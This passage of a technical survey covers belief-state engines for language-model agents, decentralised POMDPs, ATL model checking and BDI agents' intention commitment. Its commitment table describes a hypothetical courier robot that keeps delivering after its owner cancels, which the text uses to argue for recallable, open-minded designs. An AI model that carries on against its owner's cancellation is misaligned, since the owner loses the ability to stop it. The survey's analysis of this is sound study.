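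A language-model agent usually works from a growing text record of its actions and observations. The records "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" call for the same action in the tiger problem, but the model receives different text and may act differently. In *Belief-State Engine* (September 2026), Chattopadhayay and Halder propose moving belief updating from the model to a separate program of under 400 lines, which applies the formula for b′ after each observation. The program then writes the probability of each state and a fixed description of the task into a fresh prompt, and the language model picks an action without seeing the record.

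Chattopadhayay and Halder list four conditions for an agent of this kind:

- It can update its internal state from the last action and observation alone.
- Histories that lead to the same internal state give the same probabilities for the current state and the next observation.
- The internal state is a probability distribution over the environment's states.
- The agent's choice depends on its history only through that internal state.

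They prove that the ordinary belief state satisfies the first three and that any internal state satisfying the first two carries at least as much information. If the language model sees only the belief state, the whole system is a policy for the POMDP's belief-state MDP, but the model can still choose bad actions.

The system was tested on the tiger problem with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over 40 episodes. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation, and the other kept a description of its beliefs in its own words.

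| | Latest observation only | Belief in the model's own words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct door | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average number of listens | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average discounted reward | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| 95 per cent interval | −25.75 to 1.75 | −25.75 to 1.75 | −4.41 to 8.24 |

Both comparison agents opened a door on the first turn in every episode, based on a single sound. Writing down a belief in words did not change the model's behaviour, but using explicit probabilities did. Another test supports this. When the researchers switched off the correction step, the belief stayed at 0.5, and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

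The size of the benefit is much less certain. The intervals overlap, and the engine's includes zero, although the paper's text states the opposite. When the researchers ran the same system again for 25 episodes, it chose correctly in only 84 per cent of them, about the accuracy of relying on a single sound, and its average reward was −9.23. The researchers planned six comparison methods but had the budget for only these two. They did not run the two ordinary POMDP planners, so the study does not show what the language model adds. A one-line program that opens a door when the belief passes 0.9 would do well at this task.

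On a larger task with 64 states, the agent had to find and attack vulnerable machines in a network using unreliable scans. The agent that kept a belief in its own words had the highest average reward, at 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the engine and −5.40 for the agent with only the latest observation, but the intervals overlapped too much to rank them.

The engine also needs correct transition and observation probabilities, and a set of states small enough to list. If the probabilities are wrong, it calculates precise but false beliefs. If an observation has zero probability under its model, it records an error for a human to review and continues with a fixed fallback.

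An agent can sometimes discover that its model is wrong by testing it. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) gave language models a simulated robot arm that added the same unknown offset to every commanded position. The paper's system, InfoSeeker, prompts the language model to make test moves and compare the results with its commands before it plans. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker reached the target in 80 per cent of trials, while four earlier methods reached it in at most 6 per cent. With GPT-4o the gap was smaller, 22 per cent against at most 12. In a POMDP, the offset would be part of the hidden state, and a test move would serve the same purpose as listening for the tiger.

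### A summary that the model learns to write

Nobody has transition probabilities for most of the tasks given to language-model agents, such as using a website or following written instructions in a simulated house. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (*PABU*, February 2026) instead train the model to maintain its own summary. The summary contains the user's request, a phrase for the current stage of the task, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions now available, and any earlier observations the model decided to keep. At each step the model decides whether to keep the latest observation, updates the stage, and picks an action. Jiang and colleagues call the summary a belief state but say that it is not a probability distribution.

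The system learned from records of successful attempts, which another language model had labelled with stages and the observations worth keeping. Across eight environments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best earlier system trained on the same records. It averaged 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for an earlier system whose step count was reported.

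However, most of the improvement may come from the training. In an experiment on household tasks with a smaller model, ordinary training on the full history gave a success rate of 48.5 per cent. Choosing better actions to imitate raised this to 84.5 per cent. Replacing the full history with the summary added 5.5 percentage points and halved the text the model had to read.

The Belief-State Engine needs a model of the environment, but it weighs every observation correctly if that model is right. PABU works without one, but it cannot recover an observation it has dropped, and its summary does not represent how strongly two conflicting sounds support each side. In Wordle, where the whole difficulty is a hidden word, PABU succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while GPT-4-Turbo succeeded 88 per cent of the time without special training.

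### Teams whose members see different things

A decentralised POMDP describes a team that shares one reward. At each step every member picks an action, and the next state and the reward depend on all the actions. Each member then receives its own observation. A member's policy can use only its own history of observations, although a planner may work out all the policies together in advance.

A belief about the state is enough for a single agent but not for a team, as Garrido-Merchán shows with an example of two rescuers. A victim is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, and each must choose a door without talking to the other. They score 10 if both choose the victim's door and −10 if both choose the other one, and they get a penalty if they choose different doors.

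If the penalty for splitting up is 2, the best plan is for each rescuer to follow its own signal, which scores 5.36 on average. If the penalty is 20, the same plan averages −0.4, because the rescuers split up 32 per cent of the time. They do better to agree beforehand on one door and ignore their signals, which scores 0 on average. A planner that saw both signals could average 6 with either penalty.

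In both cases, a rescuer whose signal points left assigns probability 0.8 to the victim being on the left. What it should do depends on where its partner will go, which depends on what the partner has seen and how the partner responds to what it has seen. The partner faces the same problem. In a longer task, each team member has to consider the other's whole history, including what that history suggests about its own.

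This makes planning much harder. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The team's problem is in NEXP because a joint policy is an exponentially long list of histories and actions, and a computer can calculate its expected reward in exponential time.

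The proof that the problem is as hard as any in the class translates a tiling puzzle into it. The puzzle gives some types of square tile, rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and the size of a square grid. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the grid without breaking a rule, with a given type in the top left corner. The size is written in binary, so a short description can specify an enormous grid.

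In the translation, the environment picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, name tiles that break a rule for neighbouring positions, name the wrong tile for the corner, or fail any other condition of the puzzle. Otherwise it scores 0.

Each agent sees only its own position, so its policy has to assign a fixed tile to each position, which amounts to a tiling of the whole grid. An agent that saw both positions could instead choose a compatible pair of tiles each time, even if no complete tiling existed. The team can expect a score of 0 exactly when a correct tiling exists. The environment remains small because it tracks only how the two positions are related, not the positions themselves.

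No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every decentralised POMDP. This has been proved, whereas the same claim about single-agent POMDPs is only widely believed. Solving a decentralised POMDP exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### An imagined coordinator

Teams usually share some information, and *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to use it.

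1. Separate what all the members know in common from what each knows privately. The common part may grow over time but never shrinks.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common part. It cannot choose the members' actions, because good actions depend on private information. Instead it gives each member a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything the member might privately know.
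3. Each member looks up its private information in its prescription and acts. Some private information may then become common, for example because the members report what they saw.
4. The coordinator updates its belief about the state and about everyone's private information, and issues new prescriptions.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a hidden state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Its actions are prescriptions, and its hidden state includes the members' private information as well as the state of the environment. Any team policy assigns an action to each combination of common and private information, so it specifies a set of prescriptions for each piece of common information. The members can also carry out any strategy the coordinator chooses. The best expected reward is therefore the same in both problems.

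Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that each member can carry an identical copy of the coordinator, so no real coordinator has to exist. The copies issue the same prescriptions because they receive the same common information.

Suppose two agents see a shared signal, each also sees a private one, and each chooses between two actions. If every signal has two possible values, each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies, so there are 256 pairs of policies to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

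The saving disappears as private information grows. By Garrido-Merchán's count, two agents with four possible private observations and three actions each have 6,561 possible pairs of prescriptions for a single step. Three agents with eight observations and four actions each have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. The method cannot avoid this growth in general, because the original problem is NEXP-complete.

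The common-information approach is most useful when team members soon share most of what they see. Nayyar and colleagues apply it to teams that report everything after a fixed delay and to teams that pool their observations at regular intervals. If a fleet of couriers posts its camera readings every minute, its prescriptions need to cover only the last minute's readings. A designer can therefore make planning easier by having members share more information, even if it arrives late.

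Sokota and colleagues compared the approach with methods in which each agent learns its own policy. A standard learning algorithm applied to the coordinator's problem found the best joint policy in all six of the very small card games they tested, while the best of five other methods found it in four. Their own algorithm, which uses neural networks to consider only promising prescriptions, found the best policy in most runs of two larger games with up to tens of thousands of states, but it does not scale to the full card game Hanabi. An earlier method does scale to Hanabi, but its approximations are so rough that it fails on some games small enough to solve by brute force.

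The copies of the coordinator also have to be the same. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents that each send 0 or 1 and score a point only if their symbols match. One training run may settle on always sending 0 and another on always sending 1. Both teams score perfectly, but a pair with one agent from each team scores nothing.

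## Whether agents can achieve a goal with what they know

Agents in a decentralised POMDP share one reward, so they face chance but no opponents. A courier robot in a real building also meets people and machines with their own goals, and its owner may not know how likely they are to take any given action. The owner can still ask whether the robot has a way to deliver the parcel whatever the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman set out in a 2002 paper, expresses such questions as formulas.

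### Strategies that work whatever the others do

The formulas are about a concurrent game structure, which consists of:

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every state and every combination of one action per agent;
- a labelling, which lists the propositions that are true in each state.

A strategy gives an agent an action for every finite history of states. If the agents in a group A follow fixed strategies and everyone else acts freely, many different runs are possible. The truth condition covers all of them:

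⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at state s if and only if the members of A have strategies such that ψ is true of every run from s in which they follow those strategies.

Here ψ is a temporal goal, such as F d for "the parcel is eventually in room 4". In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is paired with exactly one temporal operator, while the larger language ATL\* allows any formula of linear temporal logic after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Ability operators can also be nested. For example, ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩G ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F c means that the courier can stay forever in states from which it could still get back to its charger.

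Suppose a courier is on its way to room 4 while a cleaning cart moves around the same floor.

| Courier's position | Action | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | Take the stairs | Corridor |
| Lobby | Take the lift | Landing |
| Corridor | Go straight on | Room 4 |
| Landing | Try the left or the right door | Room 4 if the cart picks the other door, otherwise the landing again |

To find the states where ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F d is true, we work backwards from the goal.

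1. Start with the set that contains only room 4.
2. Add every state where the courier has an action that leads into the set whatever the cart does. This adds the corridor. It does not add the landing, because the cart might block whichever door the courier tries.
3. Repeat. This adds the lobby, because the stairs lead to the corridor.
4. Repeat again. This adds nothing, so the set is complete.

Starting from the lobby, the courier can guarantee a delivery by taking the stairs. Starting from the landing, it can guarantee one only with the cart's cooperation. The cart alone can't guarantee to keep the courier out either, because it has to pick a door without seeing the courier's choice. Both ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F d and ⟨⟨cart⟩⟩G ¬d are therefore false on the landing.

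Goals in ATL\* can require memory. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) describes two warehouse robots that must keep fetching pallets from both a left and a right loading bay. They have to choose the same bay each time, and other traffic can block the aisle, though never on two attempts in a row. If the robots' choices depend only on the current state, the traffic can stop one of the bays from getting regular service. The robots can prevent this by remembering only which bay they served last. If each delivery adds 4 to its bay's payoff and each blockage subtracts 1 from both bays' payoffs, alternating between the bays guarantees each an average of 1/3 per step, and no joint strategy guarantees both bays more.

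ATL cannot refer to a particular strategy. Strategy logic adds variables for strategies, which a formula can quantify over and assign to agents. It can express that two robots succeed by following the same strategy, or that an agent would gain by switching to another.

### The locked safe

Suppose the parcel is in a safe with a three-digit code, and the safe locks for good after one wrong attempt. The model has 1,000 possible starting states, one for each code, and the courier can't tell them apart. In each state, entering the right code opens the safe, so by the truth condition above the courier can open it, but only with a strategy that enters a different code in each state.

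A uniform strategy gives the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent has memory, the strategy must give the same action after any two histories that the agent cannot tell apart. The policies in earlier sections were uniform by definition, because they depended only on the agent's local state.

Requiring uniform strategies does not fully solve the problem. "Enter 417" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe if the code happens to be 417. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, therefore treat two kinds of ability separately:

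- Objective ability requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state. The courier has this whatever the code is.
- Subjective ability requires a single uniform strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. The courier does not have this.

The courier knows that some strategy will open the safe, but there is no particular strategy that it knows will work. An owner who asks whether a robot can do a job usually means subjective ability. Someone assessing the threat from a burglar might prefer to consider objective ability, since the burglar could open the safe with a lucky guess.

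For a group, subjective ability requires the joint strategy to succeed from every state that any member considers possible. Suppose one courier knows the first half of a code and another knows the second half. They have this ability without exchanging a message if each types the half it knows, but not if each has to type the half that only the other knows. When several joint strategies would work, the members also need a way to settle on the same one, as did the two agents that had to send matching symbols.

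Whether an agent can achieve a goal also depends on its memory. If the safe allows any number of attempts, a courier that remembers its attempts can try every code from 000 to 999 and is certain to succeed. If the courier has no memory and the safe looks the same after every failure, a uniform strategy makes it enter the same code forever. If the safe displayed the last code tried, the courier could succeed without memory.

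### How hard it is to check

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a formula is true, given a full list of the states and transitions.

| What the agents have | ATL | ATL\* |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Polynomial time | 2EXPTIME-complete (doubly exponential time) |
| Limited information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Limited information, perfect memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

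Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions in NP. Working backwards one state at a time fails with limited information, because an action that is right in one state may be wrong in another that looks the same. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for agents without memory. The algorithm guesses a whole uniform strategy, deletes the transitions the strategy never uses, and tests whether the goal holds on every remaining path. Each test is fast, but an agent with three actions in each of 20 distinguishable situations has 3²⁰ strategies, or about 3.5 billion.

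An agent with perfect memory has infinitely many strategies. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) shows how to build a game that simulates any given Turing machine, so an algorithm for checking abilities could also determine whether the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can do for every machine. Some special cases are decidable. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves this for hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees.

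Strategy logic takes more computation to check. When agents have full information and perfect memory, checking it is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time it takes.

These results measure difficulty against the number of states, but engineers don't list every state. A building with 40 doors, each open or shut, has about 1.1 trillion states but can be described with 40 yes-or-no variables. ATL with full information takes time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of such a description.

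Huang, Chen and Su claimed in 2015 that checking compactly described systems is NEXP-complete for both ATL and ATL\* when agents have limited information and no memory. In 2026, He and colleagues corrected this to Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete for objective ability. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions in NEXP, and it is probably a larger class than NEXP. Both halves of the earlier proof fail. The argument that the problem is at least as hard as NEXP used a goal about only the next step, and checking such goals is only PSPACE-complete. The argument that the problem is no harder than NEXP relied on an algorithm that switches repeatedly between "some choice works" and "every choice works", which NEXP does not allow.

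Deciding whether an agent has subjective ability is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete even for goals about the next step. Objective ability requires only one action that works in the actual state, as with the safe, while subjective ability requires choices that work in every state that looks the same to the agent. A compact description can contain exponentially many such states.

### Agents with goals of their own

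A guarantee in ATL has to hold even if the other agents act against their own interests. A courier that must avoid collisions whatever people do may have to stay on its charger. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) notes that game structures leave out agents' preferences, and gives the example of two vehicles at a crossing. Each can go or wait, and they crash if both go at once. Neither vehicle can guarantee that it will cross, because the other might make the same choice every time.

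Li and colleagues add preferences and consider only strategies that are not dominated. A strategy is dominated if another one gives the agent a better result whatever the other agents do. For example, once one vehicle has crossed, waiting forever is dominated for the other.

A Nash equilibrium assigns each agent a strategy such that no agent could get a better result by changing only its own. If each agent's only preference is to achieve a temporal goal, then an agent whose goal fails in equilibrium could not have achieved it with any other strategy, given what the others do. Rational verification means checking whether a formula holds in some equilibrium, or in every equilibrium.

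If each vehicle's goal is to cross safely and neither randomizes, both do so in every equilibrium. A crash is not an equilibrium, because either vehicle could have waited and crossed second. It is also not an equilibrium for a vehicle never to cross, because it could have gone while the other was waiting or after the other had left.

The vehicles can still crash. One equilibrium has the first vehicle crossing before the second, and another has the reverse order. Neither contains a crash, but if each vehicle follows the equilibrium in which it crosses first, they collide.

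If a game has no equilibria, any formula trivially holds in "every equilibrium". This can happen with subgame-perfect equilibria, where the strategies must still form an equilibrium after every possible history. The requirement rules out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out, but some games then have no equilibrium. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) instead requires the formula to hold against every response that is as rational as possible. A designer who controls only one machine can fix its strategy and check the goal against all rational responses of the other agents. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies this problem.

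Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, find equilibria by trying each possible set of winners, meaning the agents that achieve their goals. For each loser, their algorithm finds the situations in which the other agents can jointly prevent it from succeeding. It then looks for a run that stays within these situations and achieves every winner's goal. A loser has no reason to change its strategy, because the others would respond by blocking it.

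Rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete when goals are written in linear temporal logic, and it becomes undecidable when there are more than two agents and they have limited information. If each agent instead maximises a long-run average reward, deciding whether a temporal formula holds in some equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, according to *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022).

### What the tools can handle

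The model checker MCMAS supports ATL with limited information and memoryless strategies, and its extensions cover parts of strategy logic. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first tool built for full ATL\*, which assumes full information. The paper compares this tool with an MCMAS extension on a scheduling problem in which several processes compete for one resource. The tools had to check whether each process has a strategy that prevents it from waiting forever.

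| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 seconds | 234 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 seconds | 60,851 seconds (about 17 hours) |

Tasks with a definite end are much easier to check, because the tool can use simpler automata. It took less than an hour and a half to check whether an agent could bring a counter to its maximum in a model with over three million states.

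Equilibria are harder to check. In 2020, Gutierrez and colleagues tested their tool EVE on a protocol in which servers exchange updates. With five servers and 32 states, EVE took 2.3 seconds to determine whether an equilibrium exists, while MCMAS did not finish within the two-hour limit. With seven servers and 128 states, EVE could no longer determine within two hours whether a given formula holds in some equilibrium.

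Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. The smallest budget that let the defenders guarantee that a particular server was not compromised at the end of ten steps was between 10 and 14, depending on how they judged suspicious signs. Real defenders cannot see most of what the attacker does, but whether such defenders can guarantee a goal is undecidable if they have perfect memory. The model therefore only restricts which actions a defender may take at each level of suspicion. A defender's strategy can still use the full state to choose among those actions, so defenders who see less might need a larger budget.

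### When the model differs from the machine

Even an exact result applies only to the model. Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, modelled one research rocket in three ways. The rocket's controller can keep the engine running or shut it down. One property they checked was that the rocket ends its flight either close to its planned path or with the engine off.

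| Model | Can the controller guarantee the property? |
|---|---|
| Exact state, no probabilities | Yes |
| Exact state, with probabilities | Yes, with probability at least 0.9 |
| Sensor readings rounded to whole numbers, with probabilities | With probability at least 0.5, but not 0.9 |

An engineer who had checked only the first two models would have promised a reliability that the controller cannot deliver with rounded readings.

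The results also depended on the length of a time step. With exact states, Kurpiewski and colleagues checked whether the controller could ensure, with probability at least 0.5, that the rocket is close to its path whenever the engine is off. The answer was yes with steps of 1 second, no with 0.5, yes with 0.2 and no with 0.1. The rocket was the same each time, so these answers partly reflect how the model divides up time. Shorter steps can also make checking take too long. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the model had 11,210 states, and the check of another property did not finish within the four-hour limit.

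The transition probabilities came from counting what happened in simulations and test flights, so they may be wrong in conditions that neither covered.

Nobody has a finite list of a language-model agent's local states or a table of its policy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) therefore uses a lighter method, checking individual messages between negotiating agents against fixed rules while the system runs. This can catch a message that breaks a rule, but it cannot establish in advance whether another agent could manoeuvre the negotiator into a position where every message it might send breaks one.

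## Intentions and commitment to plans

A courier robot with a plan for delivering its parcel must also decide how long to stick to that plan. Under decision theory, it would choose again whenever its information changed, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end once started. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, argue that neither approach suits an agent in a changing environment. An agent that keeps recalculating uses up time it needs for acting, and the situation may change again before it finishes, while an agent that never reconsiders may carry out a plan that can no longer work. They propose storing the chosen plan as an intention and reconsidering it only after a significant change.

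The idea that intentions commit an agent to a plan comes from Bratman, who denied that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) sets out his case. A desire may influence what someone does, but an intention settles it, so a person with little time need not reopen the question. An intention also rules out options, so someone who intends to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow no longer has a reason to look at train timetables. Intentions also make an agent predictable. If a courier robot intends to be at room 4 at six, it can plan to recharge at five, and a colleague can arrange to meet it there.

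Intentions usually start out incomplete. A person may decide in autumn to visit Paris in spring, and choose the weekend and the train months later. According to Bratman, people give up an intention when they have achieved it, when they believe it is impossible, or when they abandon a larger intention that it served.

### Three relations over branching time

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, turned this into a logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI). Each possible world is a tree with a single past and a branching future, where the branches are the courses of action open to the agent. "Optional ψ" means ψ is true on at least one path from the present moment, and "inevitable ψ" means ψ is true on all of them.

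Three accessibility relations link each moment to the trees the agent believes possible, the trees it has as goals, and the trees it has committed itself to. BEL φ, GOAL φ and INTEND φ are each true when φ is true in every tree the corresponding relation reaches. Unlike desires, goals must be consistent, and the agent must believe them achievable.

Every belief tree must have a goal tree that contains some or all of its branches, and every goal tree must have an intention tree that contains some or all of the goal tree's branches. For example, a courier's belief tree might have one branch for taking the corridor, one for taking the stairs and one for staying put. The goal tree contains the two branches that end in a delivery, and the intention tree contains only the corridor branch. An agent therefore believes that what it intends is possible, but need not believe that it will succeed.

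A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts should not be counted as intending the pain. If she did intend it, she would still have something left to do after a painless filling. The logic allows the goal and intention relations to also reach trees that match no belief tree, including one where the filling is painless. The filling then happens in every intention tree, but the pain is missing from at least one, so she intends only the filling. She still believes that it will hurt, so she can bring a painkiller.

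The logic still leaves some unwanted intentions because intentions, like knowledge in a Kripke model, include all their logical consequences. A courier that intends to deliver the parcel therefore also intends to "deliver it or burn it".

### Intention as a persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published a different account in 1990. They defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action, instead of giving it a relation of its own. Meyer and colleagues present a simplified version in three steps:

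- An agent has φ as an achievement goal if it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is false now.
- It has φ as a persistent goal if it will keep that achievement goal until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
- It intends φ if φ is a persistent goal and it believes it will bring φ about by an action of its own.

In Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent prefers only worlds it believes possible. If a dental patient who wants a filling believes that fillings always hurt, every world she prefers contains both the filling and the pain. Cohen and Levesque can deny that she intends the pain if she will at some point stop believing that the filling will hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that this fails for a patient who never stops believing it.

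Another difficulty is that an agent may never be able to observe whether it has achieved a goal. Suppose a general sends a message and believes that no news of its arrival will ever come back. Under the definition above, the general can have the message's arrival as a goal, but expects never to be able to drop that goal. Herzig and Longin therefore require the agent to aim at *believing* that φ is true, which this general cannot expect to achieve.

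### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff let the designer choose separately when an agent drops an intention. Suppose the courier intends to deliver a parcel to room 4 and finds crates in the corridor.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | The stairs are open | Both routes are blocked for good | The owner cancels the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Takes the stairs | Keeps trying | Keeps going |
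| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Takes the stairs | Gives up | Keeps going |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | Takes the stairs | Gives up | Stops |

As a formula, single-minded commitment is

INTEND(inevitable F φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable F φ) U (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(optional F φ))].

Unlike the U of linear temporal logic, this U also allows the intention to last forever. Blind commitment omits the last condition, and open-minded commitment replaces BEL with GOAL in that condition.

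An agent must believe that what it intends is possible, so the blind courier can keep its intention only by refusing to believe that both routes are blocked for good. Similarly, the single-minded courier can carry on after the cancellation only by refusing to give up the goal. If the owner wants to be able to call the courier back, the courier needs open-minded commitment, at least to the delivery itself. It can still be single-minded about its route, so that it doesn't reconsider the stairs halfway up.

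Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that every intention eventually ends, and prove that a blindly committed agent will then inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed. They point out that the proof does not use the axiom connecting intentions to actions, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. If the crates never move and there is no other route, the theorem implies only that a blindly committed courier with true beliefs cannot satisfy all the axioms.

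### From the logic to working software

An agent cannot run this logic directly, because working out what follows from its beliefs could take unlimited time. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff described a practical version with three simplifications. Beliefs are plain facts about the present, without "or" or "if". Programmers write a library of plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a precondition and a list of steps. An intention is a stack of these plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top. The program then repeats a cycle:

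1. Read new events, such as a request or a changed belief.
2. Find the plans whose trigger matches an event and whose precondition is true.
3. Choose among them and add the chosen plans to the intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention. If that step is a subgoal, it becomes a new event.
5. Drop intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

The courier might have two plans for the event "deliver to room 4", one with the precondition "corridor clear" and one with "corridor blocked". A programmer can add another plan to handle a third case without changing these two.

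Their main application was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and sequencing the landings, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. The sequencing agent was single-minded, meaning that it kept a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Classical decision theory would have required it to recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still meet its landing time.

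The cycle needs little computing power. *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) found that a small two-wheeled robot spent most of its cycle time carrying out actions and little of it deciding what to do.

### Checking an agent program

Explicit plans also make it possible to verify an agent's decisions. The model checker AJPF does this for programs in the agent language Gwendolen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) stresses that AJPF checks the agent's actual code in advance, so the checking does not slow the agent down. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applies AJPF to a Gwendolen program that controls a vehicle. The properties to check are temporal formulas with extra operators for what the agent believes, intends, does and perceives.

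Suppose the courier's program receives two yes-or-no reports in each cycle, one on the corridor and one on the stairs. It also stores whether it intends to deliver and whether it believes it has arrived. This gives at most 2⁴ = 16 states. Its designer checks two properties against every possible sequence of reports:

- G (B no-route → F ¬I deliver): whenever the courier believes there is no route, it eventually drops its intention to deliver.
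- F B arrived: the courier eventually believes it has arrived.

The first property holds if the program drops impossible intentions in every cycle. The second fails because both routes might stay blocked, but it holds if the designer assumes that one route stays open and that the position sensor eventually reports arrival. Even then, the proof covers only what the courier believes, so a courier whose sensor is off by one door would satisfy the formula outside room 5.

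*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) simplifies the structure of agent programs and translates them for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. The simpler structure keeps down the number of states, which can double with each extra yes-or-no report. The agent can also query the PRISM model while running to compare the consequences of its options.

### Adding a language model

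Language-model agents do not reliably detect when a goal has become impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, some of them old by then, on 50 planning tasks written in plain language. A hidden formal model determined whether each action was allowed and whether any plan existed. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the agents recognised this in under 10 per cent of episodes. They also almost never gave up on a solvable task, so their behaviour was closer to blind commitment than to single-minded commitment.

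One response is to leave commitment to ordinary code. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that language models propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine which ones the agent adopts, monitors and revises. Several prototypes divide the work roughly this way.

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues kept the whole cycle rule-based and used a language model only to write missing plans. Their agent had to reach its home on a grid but started with no plan for getting there. The model could invent new subgoals but not new actions. For example, it could write one plan to move in a random free direction and another to pick that direction. In five runs per model, GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, Claude 3.7 three times, DeepSeek V3 twice and Gemini 2.5 Pro once. Gemini wrote the most general plans but succeeded least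 often, so plans that look reusable may still fail. With so few runs, the ranking of these 2025 models is uncertain.

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) had a language model extract beliefs from a question, write a plan and carry out the steps, with a program checking each result. Using Qwen3-8B, a small model, the agent correctly answered 5 of 53 questions from the GAIA benchmark, and 7 when it had three attempts at each. They did not test the same model without the BDI architecture, so these scores do not show whether the architecture helped.

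About 90 per cent of the checks tested only whether a belief with the right name existed. One question asked how many thousand hours a marathon champion would need to run to the Moon. The correct answer was 17, but the agent looked up the speed of light instead of the runner's pace and answered about 0.0004. With a plan saved from an earlier run, it looked up the right numbers and answered 16.95, which was marked wrong because it was not rounded.

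*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) directly tested the value of stored commitments. An agent playing a video game never abandoned its plan when code managed a plan store, but did so at essentially every step without the store. However, abandonment was measured against the plan the full system would have adopted, which the agent without the store never saw, so the result is weak evidence of whether that agent would have kept to a plan of its own. The result also comes from three runs per version on one game, and one of the runs without the store gave no usable score. No version of the system completed a level in any of the 52 runs in the wider study.

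The conditions for dropping an intention need as much care as the way it is stored. The system in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) removes withdrawn intentions, as open-minded commitment requires, but it also drops a one-off intention as soon as the agent issues the corresponding action. A courier built this way would drop its intention to open a door after sending the command, even if the door had jammed.

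### Intention as a reason for acting

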